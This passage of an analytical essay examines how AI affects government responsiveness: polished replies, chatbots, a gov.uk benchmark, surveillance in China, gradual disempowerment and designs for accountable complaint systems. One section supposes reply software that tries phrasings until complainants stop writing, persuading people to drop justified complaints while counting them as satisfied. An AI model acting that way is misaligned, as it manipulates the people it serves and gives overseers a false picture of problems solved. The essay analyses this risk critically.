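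The raters also differed from many of the people who write to governments. Nearly nine in ten of the citizens had a degree, almost three-quarters were 35 or younger, and they were judging replies to other people's problems. A tenant with a leaking roof will judge a reply partly by whether anyone fixes the roof. Zhang and Nie add that people who know AI was involved may find a reply's sympathy less sincere. Their experiment can't show how much difference this makes, but it could matter a great deal in places such as Singapore, where the government has not said whether residents are told that AI helped write a reply.

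### What happens to an angry letter

The model made citizens' messages easier to answer, which helps people who write badly when upset. But officials can also learn something from anger. In the experiment with Chinese county governments, officials replied more often when a man hinted at collective action or threatened to go to their superiors. Software that makes every letter polite might remove the sentence that would have got him a reply.

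Somewhat reassuringly, civil servants rated the rewritten messages much politer but not detectably less urgent. This was true even for emergencies, where politeness rose from 3.33 to 4.15 without a significant drop in urgency, probably because a problem such as a burst gas pipe is alarming however politely it is described.

They may also have seen slightly less need for empathy, especially in complaints, where the average fell from 3.50 to 3.24, though it rose a little in emergencies. These breakdowns by type of message are less reliable than the overall results. For example, Zhang and Nie report that a rise from 3.89 to 3.91 in the clarity of replies to service requests is highly significant, which is implausible with only about 260 ratings. Civil servants who handled the public's messages regularly also saw less need for empathy than those who did so only occasionally, and this difference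 was larger than the overall drop.

However, an official may agree that a broken boiler is urgent and still leave it until next week if he expects no trouble from the tenant. The civil servants did not rate how likely the writer was to protest or to appeal to somebody more senior, and they did not have to act on the messages, so it is still unknown whether softening a letter changes what officials do. Researchers could test this by repeating the county experiment with two versions of each letter, one as written and one softened by a model.

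The loss may be smaller than critics fear. The man in the county experiment made his threats calmly, so a carefully designed program might have left them in. Wang and colleagues also found that on the national message board, a negative tone accounts for little of the advantage that complaints have over other messages in getting answered, so complaints seem likely to keep most of that advantage if their tone is changed.

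It also matters who softens the letter. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve her letter can read the result and put her threat back before she sends it. If the government's software rewrites her letter after it arrives, she won't know what the official read. Keeping her original next to the polished version would avoid most of this problem, if officials had time to look at both.

### When AI advises and when it decides

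Polishing a letter doesn't change who made the decision. Other experiments have tested whether people are less willing to accept a decision when AI played a part in it, with separate questions about input, throughput and output legitimacy.

In *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), 1,205 Germans read about one of two ways to choose sites for wind turbines. In one, a council of citizens selected possible areas. In the other, an AI system proposed them, using technical and geographical data and information on local people's characteristics and acceptance of wind power. A regional authority had the final say in both. Participants then rated statements about their influence, such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process" (input), about whether the process was fair (throughput), and about whether it would achieve its goals and whether they accepted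 the decision (output).

The version with AI scored slightly lower on input legitimacy, but showed no detectable difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Some participants also read a quotation from the economics minister that presented energy as a weapon in an economic conflict, but this did not noticeably change their willingness to accept AI's involvement. The quotation may have added little because, by the time of the survey in summer 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy a security issue for many Germans.

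The findings match those of an earlier experiment on the European Union's budget by two of the same researchers, which also tested letting AI decide alone. Participants rated this option lower than a decision by politicians alone on all three kinds of legitimacy, but they rated politicians who took advice from AI lower only on input legitimacy. The United Arab Emirates' plan for agents that decide autonomously is closer to the AI-only option, which did worst.

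The small input gap in the wind-power experiment is surprising because the human version gave citizens a council, while the AI version only collected data about them. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two whole arrangements and did not isolate the effect of AI. Perhaps people care less about a council than its supporters think. They may also doubt that anyone like them would get a seat on it.

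Both experiments concerned European democracies, where people can compare an AI system with politicians they helped to elect. Residents of Beijing or Dubai have less say in government to begin with, so using AI might do less harm to their governments' legitimacy in this respect. They might even prefer software if they regard local officials as corrupt or biased. But the European results are not evidence for either prediction. In addition, none of the participants was judging a decision about their own home or income.

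### A polite answer can be wrong

The chatbot that handles requests to Atlanta's 311 line shows how people react when dealing with their own problems. It matches keywords instead of using a language model. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 residents, community leaders and officials, and on 144 comments from the city's user survey.

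Many complaints were about being misunderstood. One user asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Another had to report a damaged pavement as a problem with the street because the chatbot would not otherwise open a case. When the chatbot asked which city they were in, all the interviewees typed "Atlanta". But the metropolitan area has 140 municipalities, and some people who say they live in Atlanta live in another one.

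A modern language model would probably solve most of these problems, but it wouldn't change what happened to reports after people made them. Through the chatbot, people could find out only whether their case was open or closed. A government official told the researchers that the case system automatically closed chatbot reports when a deadline passed, even if nobody had dealt with them. This is worse than an official closing a case perfunctorily, because the official at least has to write something. One resident described reporting a problem as "yelling into an outer space and no one hears it".

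Some interviewees missed the sympathy of a human operator, but others were happy with a computer that didn't act human. Zhou and colleagues recommend showing people how many neighbours have reported the same problem instead of giving the chatbot a warmer personality. A community member said that learning how many others were affected might prompt people to contact their city councillor. Knowing that others share their problem would make people feel heard. It would also put more pressure on the city, so a government that fears collective action would have good reason to prefer the warmer personality.

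The interviewees were unusually interested in local affairs, and the chatbot handled under 3 percent of the city's 311 requests, so the study is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

Language models bring a different risk, because they can give a wrong answer in confident, friendly prose. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built a test from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. It contains 22,066 questions on matters such as benefits, tax and immigration, each with an expected answer. A language model wrote the questions and answers from these pages, imitating how people ask for advice online.

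To score a reply, software splits it into claims and compares them with the facts in the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts, and a model makes ten claims, of which six are correct. Its precision is 60 percent (six of ten claims) and its recall is 75 percent (six of eight facts). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 67 percent. A reply therefore scores poorly if it leaves out most of the facts or includes them among many errors.

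The 11 models tested averaged between 75 and 87 percent without sample answers to imitate. Scores varied widely from question to question. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, scored 96 percent on its median question but averaged only 81 percent because some of its answers were very poor. The models declined to answer fewer than 2 percent of questions, so people rarely got a warning, even when the answer was badly wrong.

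The scores are only a rough guide to accuracy. A true statement can count as an error if the expected answer leaves it out, which would make the models look worse than they are. But the small model that judged the answers may also have accepted unsupported claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 87 percent, while making about 17 more claims per answer than gov.uk required. If an expected answer had ten facts, the judge would have had to accept about 21 of the model's 27 claims as supported by those facts. Either many claims repeated each other or the judge wrongly accepted some.

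All of these models answered from memory, and newer ones have since replaced several of them. An assistant that looks up the current official page should do better. But these errors are hard to catch. If a chatbot kindly but wrongly tells a carer that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may thank it, never apply, and be counted as a satisfied user.

### Can a reply system persuade instead of listen?

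Governments also use complaint channels to improve their image. Turkey's presidency runs a petition portal called CIMER, which received more than six million petitions in 2022. People use it to report petty corruption or ask for help, and the government publishes affectionate letters to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and stories of problems solved. Although CIMER is not an AI system, its publicity shows how a government can benefit from appearing to listen.

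Sinanoglu and von Schiller (2025), in *E-government tools, authoritarian propaganda and regime support*, tested this publicity on about 4,600 people in Turkey. A control group read a neutral description of the portal. The other groups also read one of three sets of messages based on those the government had published:

- complaints that CIMER had resolved, such as a neighbourhood's complaint about drug dealing;
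- emotional letters to Erdoğan, including one from a seven-year-old who called him "Grandpa Tayyip";
- letters thanking him for bridges, weapons and hospitals.

The stories of resolved complaints raised trust even among opposition voters. Their odds of expressing more trust rose by 36 to 47 percent for government institutions overall, the health ministry and the election council. If half of them would otherwise have reached a given level of trust, about 59 percent would reach it after reading the stories. They also gave CIMER about 1,700 lira more when asked to divide an imaginary 40,000. But it is easier to be generous with imaginary money, and the survey measured attitudes soon after people read the messages, so the effect may have faded.

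Erdoğan gained much less. Among supporters of his governing coalition, all three sets of messages lowered estimates of his popularity, by 3.5 to 5.3 percent. The question was about his popularity with others, so the drop doesn't mean that these supporters liked him less. Among religious conservatives, the emotional letters reduced support for rule by a strong leader, while Turkish nationalists became more willing to accept a leader who bends the rules. With so many groups and outcomes, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the gain in trust in institutions appeared in several groups.

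Sinanoglu and von Schiller suggest that loyal supporters may have grown tired of propaganda, or that the messages reminded them of the country's problems. If the second explanation is right, this kind of persuasion has a limit, because each success story also describes a failure. In the drug-dealing story, residents had petitioned the municipality and waited four and a half months without result before CIMER stepped in.

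An AI reply system could avoid that drawback by persuading people privately. It would respond to each person's grievance when they raised it, with arguments tailored to them. Suppose a resident writes that the new bus doesn't stop at the clinic. The system could explain that the route saves most passengers ten minutes and suggest a connecting service. It might also pass her complaint to the people who plan the route, or it might just close the case. She would receive the same letter either way, so she couldn't tell from it whether anyone had listened.

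A government can try to persuade people and still listen to them. When Singapore's government explains why it refuses price controls, it is trying to persuade people, and the explanation is honest if it gives the real reasons for the decision and leaves people free to object. The risk that persuasion will replace listening grows when an office gets credit for satisfaction. Software could try thousands of phrasings and keep those after which people stopped writing, whether their problem had been solved or the software had talked them into giving up.

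None of these experiments tested whether a tailored reply can make someone drop a justified complaint. The Turkish results show that a government can win trust by displaying responsiveness to people who have asked it for nothing, and the Chinese results show that better wording alone can make a reply seem more attentive. Together they make the risk credible but don't establish its size.

### Feeling heard and being heard

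One tenant who reports a leaking roof might receive a curt note and a visit from a roofer. Another might receive a thoughtful letter about the misery of damp bedrooms, but no roofer. Only the first tenant was heard, though she may not feel that she was. The letter may make the other tenant feel heard for several weeks, even though nobody has acted on her complaint.

Surveys can easily confuse a reply's sympathy with its substance. Zhang and Nie defined feeling heard as how far a reply conveyed understanding and addressed the concern, so a single rating covered both. In follow-up calls, Beijing asks residents separately whether the office solved the problem and whether they are satisfied. This makes it possible to spot an office that is getting better at writing replies faster than it is getting better at solving problems.

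Feeling heard is valuable in itself, especially when a government has good reason to refuse a request. But it does harm when it keeps people from taking a complaint further. The tenant who received the thoughtful letter may wait until it is too late to appeal, whereas a rude refusal might have sent her straight to a higher office. If she waits, that office also won't learn from her that somebody below is failing to repair roofs.

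A city could test for this by randomly choosing half of its real complainants to receive replies that AI had made warmer. Six months later, it would check who had appealed and inspect the roofs for leaks. If the people who received warmer replies had appealed less often but had just as many leaks, the software would have weakened their voice while making them feel better about how the city treated them.

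## Could data and surveillance make consultation unnecessary for rulers?

A reply system that talks people out of their complaints still has to hear from them first. Rulers might eventually manage without hearing from them at all, if data told them what they wanted to know and they no longer depended on the people who complain. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken states' reasons to serve their citizens even if nobody plans it. Applied to consultation, their argument has four steps:

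1. Rulers listen to citizens because they need information, labour, taxes and compliance from them.
2. AI can supply information and labour that used to come only from people.
3. Rulers with AI also need less tax from ordinary people, because automated businesses bring in revenue, and less willing compliance, because machines can do much of the policing.
4. Rulers therefore have less reason to listen.

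The historical part of the argument comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators depend on people such as police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd takes the palace.

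In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, public services may be excellent. Crime and petty corruption could fall, and the government could earn considerable performance legitimacy. But consultations and protests might lose their influence because officials would no longer need much cooperation from citizens. Sharing out the wealth from AI wouldn't restore that influence, since people who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them.

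*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Governments already have software that supplies information, while machines that could replace most taxpayers and soldiers are still only forecast. But the argument doesn't require complete replacement. Chinese officials answer complaints largely because their superiors check on them. If those superiors needed citizens somewhat less, they could stop checking long before machines did all the work.

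### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a preview of what AI might do. People who pay no taxes have less reason to take part in politics, and a ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite.

The evidence on resource wealth partly supports this comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen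 Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of much more of the revenue.

Oil therefore seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. If AI revenue works the same way, it will matter most in countries where citizens already have little power.

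Rulers of rentier states still listen to their people, however. The United Arab Emirates does not tax personal income, yet its rulers still hear requests in the majlis. A ruler who keeps people loyal by giving them things has to know what they want.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and security forces, and AI could replace many of them. It may overstate the danger in another, because AI income depends on chips, electricity, engineers and paying customers, and whoever controls these could bargain with the government. But companies would hold most of that bargaining power, and ordinary citizens, such as a tenant with a leaking roof, would have little.

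### Surveillance, arrests and welfare in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested the related idea that surveillance leads dictators to make more arrests and spend less on welfare. A dictator can prevent an uprising by arresting the people most likely to start one or by spending money to keep everyone else content. People hide their views from him, which is the core of the dictator's dilemma, so he often can't tell who his committed opponents are and spends money on everybody. A village clinic won't win over a committed opponent, but it may persuade her neighbours to stay at home when she calls for a protest. Surveillance makes her easier to find, so he should be more able to arrest her and have less need to spend money on her neighbours.

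The test used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop her, so surveillance directly blocks a consultation channel.

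About 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. A second comparison covered political prisoners and public services in 660 counties and districts that completed pilot street-camera systems between 2008 and 2012.

| Outcome | Places with surveillance compared with others |
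|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| Political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county each year, when the average was 0.13 |
| Welfare spending | Grew by about 31 million yuan less per county |
| Agricultural spending | Grew by about 10 million yuan less per county |
| Education spending | No clear difference |
| Hospital beds | 2.4 percent fewer |

Counties with surveillance increased welfare spending more slowly than other counties did. Their total shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture spending was about 60 percent larger than their extra security spending, so they weren't simply moving money to the police.

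The spending results cover only two years after the first phase ended. The ministry had praised the police in the prefectures that finished early, so those prefectures may have differed from the rest in other ways. By 2017 the gap in arrests between pilot counties and others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide.

These findings are compatible with the evidence that online petitions led Chinese cities to extend welfare, because a city might spend less than it would have without surveillance and still respond to petitions. If the declining-dependence argument is right, petitions should have less effect where there is more surveillance, but neither study tested that. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on resource income, so it can't be applied to the UAE.

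In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied a newer technology, facial recognition. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local security agencies bought from AI companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local agencies' purchases of facial recognition increased by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, they repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, and the effect was nearly twice as large.

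The researchers also used weather to test whether the technology curbs unrest. Some weather makes unrest more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The evidence for the smaller effect is statistically weaker than the result on purchases, and places that buy more facial recognition may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

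Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that AI reduces a ruler's need for people, though the remaining officers can still refuse orders. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest released about 49 percent more software over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, which makes similar tools easier for other governments to get. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability.

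They measured unrest, not how officials treat complaints. Hints of collective action raised reply rates in the county experiment, but they may no longer do so if facial recognition makes them less alarming. But surveillance may not keep people quiet indefinitely. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that its effect on everyday obedience fades as people get used to it. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the inconsistent findings on surveillance and protest partly to researchers grouping different tools together. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves, while software that identifies people lets the authorities intervene.

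### Fear spoils the data

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed, arguing that officials whose careers depend on figures will falsify them, and that software that learns from false figures will repeat the errors. Dictatorships also have fewer critics who might notice the errors.

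*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) concedes that these claims were only plausible, but describes a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang that supports them. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. People on Weibo censor themselves, so their posts contain few examples of what they might write in a crisis, and the model was bad at recognising such writing. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

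Censors lack candid data, but they can import some of it from democracies. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that free speech there can therefore improve the tools of repression elsewhere. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks imported posts are only partly useful because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign sites. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost.

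Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more data and more computing power are not enough to solve the problem. This is convincing for opinions people are afraid to express anywhere, but less so for everyday complaints, which they are less afraid to make. Current language models have also been trained on a great deal of uncensored text, so they probably start with an advantage over a model trained only on Weibo.

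Sensors can also bypass officials who falsify figures, unless the officials tamper with the sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the readings.

### Finding 100 people in a million

Even with honest data, rulers would face what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "calibration dilemma". Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people.

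The dilemma is sharpest when threats are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning an uprising, and the software correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 of the plotters, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent residents. The police now have a list of 10,098 names, and fewer than one in 100 is a plotter. A higher threshold for flagging people might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but miss 20 plotters instead of one.

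The arithmetic is right, but Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that it makes a perfect police state mathematically impossible. The list has already ruled out 99 percent of the city. If the police ran a second check that was just as accurate but made unrelated mistakes, about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people would remain. In practice, the two checks would share many mistakes, because a plotter who leaves her phone at home may escape both. A ruler who cares little about innocent people could also have all 10,098 people on the list questioned, but this might provoke the kind of anger that followed the misuse of health codes in Henan.

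The dilemma doesn't protect people the police already know. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying someone whose picture is on file. Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that Moscow police have used Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition payment system, to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before new ones. Persistent petitioners are in the same position, since they have given the government their names.

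### Common grievances are easy to count

Potholes and unpaid wages are common, so a larger share of the cases that software flags will be real, which helps the ruler. Suppose employers in the same city owe wages to 200,000 people, and software that reads bank records is again 99 percent accurate.

| | 100 plotters | 200,000 unpaid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 99 | 198,000 |
| People flagged by mistake | 9,999 | 8,000 |
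| Share of flagged people who are real cases | 1% | 96% |
| Share of the city flagged | 1.01% | 20.6% |
| True share of the city | 0.01% | 20% |

A mayor who trusted the raw count would think plotters were 100 times as common as they are, but his estimate of unpaid wages would be nearly right. He wouldn't need to identify the unpaid workers, because an honest survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would usually estimate their share to within 2.5 percentage points. So the difficulty of predicting rare threats may protect secret opponents, but it doesn't give a ruler a reason to keep a hotline for reporting potholes.

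Citizens could benefit from this kind of measurement. Heating meters would reveal the cold buildings whose tenants never call New York's 311 line, and bank records could expose employers whose workers are too frightened to complain.

But learning about a problem doesn't give a ruler a reason to solve it. China's government already knew from Beijing's hotline that people objected to lockdowns before protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022. It eased the rules the following month, when the economy was also under strain. The government still needed the public to comply, even though it had the most extensive surveillance system in the world.

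Iran's rulers faced even larger protests in January 2026 and did not give way. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that street cameras did not deter millions of people from protesting, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. It still needed people who were willing to shoot, though not all of them had to be Iranian. This part of the declining-dependence argument is the most worrying, because a ruler with reliable autonomous weapons would not need such people.

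### What only people can say

A pressure sensor can locate a broken pipe before anyone calls, but the water company still has to decide when to shut off water to the street. A daytime shutoff would lose a café its customers, and a nighttime one would leave a man without the water he needs for his dialysis machine. The sensor data doesn't show what either loss would mean, so somebody has to explain that to the company.

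| Problem | What data can reveal | What people have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipe | Where it leaks and how badly | Which hours without water would do the least harm |
| Unpaid wages | Which employers missed a payday | Whether workers would rather wait than see the firm close |
| Bus route | How many passengers board at each stop | Who has given up travelling, and why |
| Demolition | The size and price of each home | Whether a small flat nearby is better than a large one far away |

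The boundary between the two columns can move. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. If thousands of families had already picked between the small flat and the large one, software could probably predict the next family's choice quite well. But the prediction relies on earlier families having had a real choice, and it would be less reliable for a new kind of problem or for people who change their minds after talking to their neighbours.

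A family might also reject both flats and ask why the city has to demolish the street. Software that only predicts which flat they will choose can't produce that objection. Singapore's AI personas do raise objections to policy, but they depend on past focus groups and would gradually fall out of date without new ones.

Consulting people also affects whether they cooperate. A family ordered to leave its home may resent the order even if an algorithm has assigned it the right flat, but may move without police force if it has had a say. So as long as a ruler needs compliance, he has a reason to consult, even if the software's predictions are excellent.

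Sensors are therefore likely to replace reports of physical faults first. The remaining complaints would mostly be disputes about demolitions, school places and policy, which hotline staff find much harder to resolve than potholes. The hotline's resolution rate would fall even if its staff worked as well as before. A ruler who judged the hotline by that rate might close it even though sensors could not replace the calls it still received.

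## What design keeps an automated government responsive?

A government can keep its complaint channels open and still learn little from them. Offices close cases they haven't solved, software files complaints under the wrong heading, and people with unusual problems can't find anyone with the power to help. Seven design choices address these failures. Experiments on complaints or similar problems support some of them, while the evidence for others is mostly what went wrong without them.

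### Call the people who complained

An office that grades itself has good reason to count a polite reply as a solution, so an independent body should check its work. Each month, that body would draw a random sample of closed cases, phone the people who complained and ask whether the problem is gone. It would also send inspectors to some of the addresses, since a resident may not know that a repair will fail next winter. The sample has to be random, because an office that picks which residents to call will pick the satisfied ones.

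A large experiment in India suggests that officials do better work when they expect such calls. In 2018 the state of Telangana was distributing payments to millions of farmers. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned that someone would phone farmers to ask whether the money had arrived. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* that 7.8 percent fewer farmers missed out in those areas. The calls cost less than four cents for each extra dollar delivered. The effect was modest, though, and a farmer can say whether a payment arrived more easily than a tenant can judge whether a damp wall is fixed for good.

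Beijing already phones hotline users, but the city runs these calls itself and uses them to produce the 97 percent resolution rate it publishes. An auditor or a university could repeat the calls cheaply, because about 400 completed interviews are enough to estimate a city-wide rate to within five percentage points. Ranking offices costs far more, because the same precision for each of Beijing's 333 street offices and townships would take about 133,000 interviews a month. Extra calls won't correct the estimate if dissatisfied people are less likely to pick up, so whoever makes the calls should also publish how many people they failed to reach.

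Even a small sample can influence an official who would rather send an empty reply than repair a roof, if the penalty depends on the office's estimated rate of empty replies and not only on the few that callers catch.

### Take the case away from the accused office

An office can avoid dealing with a complaint about itself by labelling it as something harmless or by closing the case. To prevent this, a central desk assigns the label and shows it to the person who complained, who can correct it. The office may propose closing the case, but the case stays open until that person agrees or a reviewer from outside the office decides that nothing more can reasonably be done.

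Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat became more accurate when auditors were made more independent of the factories they inspected. Factories had chosen and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For randomly selected factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors became 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

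Complaints also had a larger advantage over other messages on China's centrally run message board than on Wuhan's own website, but that comparison didn't test what happens when an office loses the power to close a case.

The main drawback is that some people will never agree to close a case. Officials in Beijing already complain of repeated demands from the same callers. One solution is to let anyone reopen a case once and make the outside reviewer's decision final after that. A central desk also has less information about local responsibilities than the offices do, so the offices need a quick way to contest an assignment, as China's 2025 hotline guideline requires.

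### Publish the refusals

F District's petition office chose which petitions to publish, and published far fewer once publication stopped counting in officials' reviews. A government that wants a lasting public record therefore has to require officials to publish every case. With names removed, the record would list each case's subject, the office responsible, the outcome, the reason for any refusal and how long any open case has been waiting. A resident whose request for a bus stop was refused could then see that forty others on the same route had received the same answer.

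There is good experimental evidence from China that publicity makes officials act. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues arranged for citizens to complain about companies that had broken pollution limits, randomly assigning them to complain publicly on the social network Weibo or privately to the regulator. Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones brought smaller improvements. Regulators also worked harder when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to the posts. These were new complaints about companies, so the experiment doesn't show whether publishing refusals afterwards would work equally well.

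Publishing the record can harm the people it is meant to help. In a small village, everyone may know who complained about a violent neighbour even if the record omits the name, so some cases should appear only as part of a total. Officials may also try to improve the record by relabelling refusals as "enquiries answered", which is another reason for someone else to do the labelling.

### Name an official who can overrule the software

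People could sometimes get their own Robodebt debts cancelled, but the government kept using the method that produced them. An effective remedy would need to correct the rule as well as the individual case. Each automated service would have a named official with the authority to change its decisions. Anyone refused would receive specific reasons and could appeal to a body outside the ministry. If an appeal succeeded because the rule was wrong, the ministry would have to find everyone else in the same position and correct their cases too.

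European Union law contains several of these elements. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company makes such decisions under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Governments usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automation, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

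The word "alone" leaves a gap, because an agency can have an official approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

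The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, including decisions about public benefits. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, including the duty to provide human oversight, until as late as December 2027.

People also need to know when software was involved in a decision. The OECD recommends public registers of automated systems and clear ways to seek redress. The Netherlands opened a register in 2022 that describes the government's algorithms and explains how to object to a decision based on one.

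The case for this choice rests mainly on Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They show how much harm a bad rule can do when nobody with authority is willing to reconsider it, but not how many errors a better appeal system would catch. The earlier estimate of 150 reviewers for 10 million decisions a year suggests that the cost would be manageable if only contested decisions go to a person.

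### Keep offline and anonymous routes

A multilingual assistant helps a migrant worker with a smartphone, but does little for someone who has no phone or can't explain the problem to a machine. The OECD recommends in-person or low-tech alternatives and wants governments to use the time that AI saves to provide them. People can also use a counter with one experienced clerk to report that the assistant has misunderstood them. But the ministry then has to run two systems, and it will be tempted to close the counter once few people use it, although those few may have the greatest need.

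Anonymity addresses a different problem, fear. *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) measures its effect in China with a list experiment. Half the respondents saw several harmless statements and gave only the number they agreed with. The others saw the same list plus a statement supporting the regime. The difference between the two groups' average numbers estimates the share of people who support the regime, without any individual revealing an opinion. When the researchers asked directly, support was about 25 percentage points higher. This was a web survey, and people may hide even more on a channel that records their official identity, such as Vietnam's VNeID.

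Officials can't easily ask an anonymous writer for more details, but a case number solves this by letting the writer return to read and answer their questions. One person can also send a thousand anonymous letters, which does the most damage to policy consultations.

In a public consultation, a government could check that someone is a resident without learning what that person wrote. The cryptographer David Chaum described the basic method, known as a blind signature, in the early 1980s. An identity office signs a digital token without seeing its contents, and the resident attaches the token to a comment. The office running the consultation can verify the signature, but neither office can match the comment to a name. People still have to trust that the app works as promised, and cryptography can't protect someone who fills in the form while a police officer watches.

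### Make summaries lead back to the original words

Suppose a city consults the public about a new bus depot and receives 10,000 submissions. Two hundred warn that drivers leaving the gate won't be able to see children crossing to a nearby school. The official summary lists only themes that appear in more than 5 percent of submissions. The warning appears in only 2 percent, so the summary omits it, even though every figure it reports is correct. A threshold makes some sense for opinions, where it matters how many people share them, but a single accurate report of a hazard should be enough for someone to go and check the gate.

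In a similar example from *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), 200 people worry about how a transit plan will affect an immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool might fold their concern into a general "community impact" category or drop it.

A traceable summary would keep the warning visible. Each theme would link to the submissions behind it, and the small themes would appear in full after the large ones. Writers could look up how the software had labelled their submissions and object if a label was wrong. Any report of danger would go to an official, however few people had made it. Weinberg also wants participants to check AI-written summaries before decision-makers see them.

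People reading by hand might also miss the warning. Analysts usually list themes from a sample of responses, and the UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions internal guidance that recommends sampling 100 to 200. A random sample of 150 would include at least one of the 200 warnings about 95 percent of the time. If only 20 people had given the warning, that would fall to 26 percent. Software that processes every response could do better if its designers make it look for rare points.

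#### How the UK government's tools compare with people

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government software team, built a tool called Consult to analyse them. Consult generates a list of themes from all the responses, and officials can edit the list. A language model then labels each response with the themes it contains.

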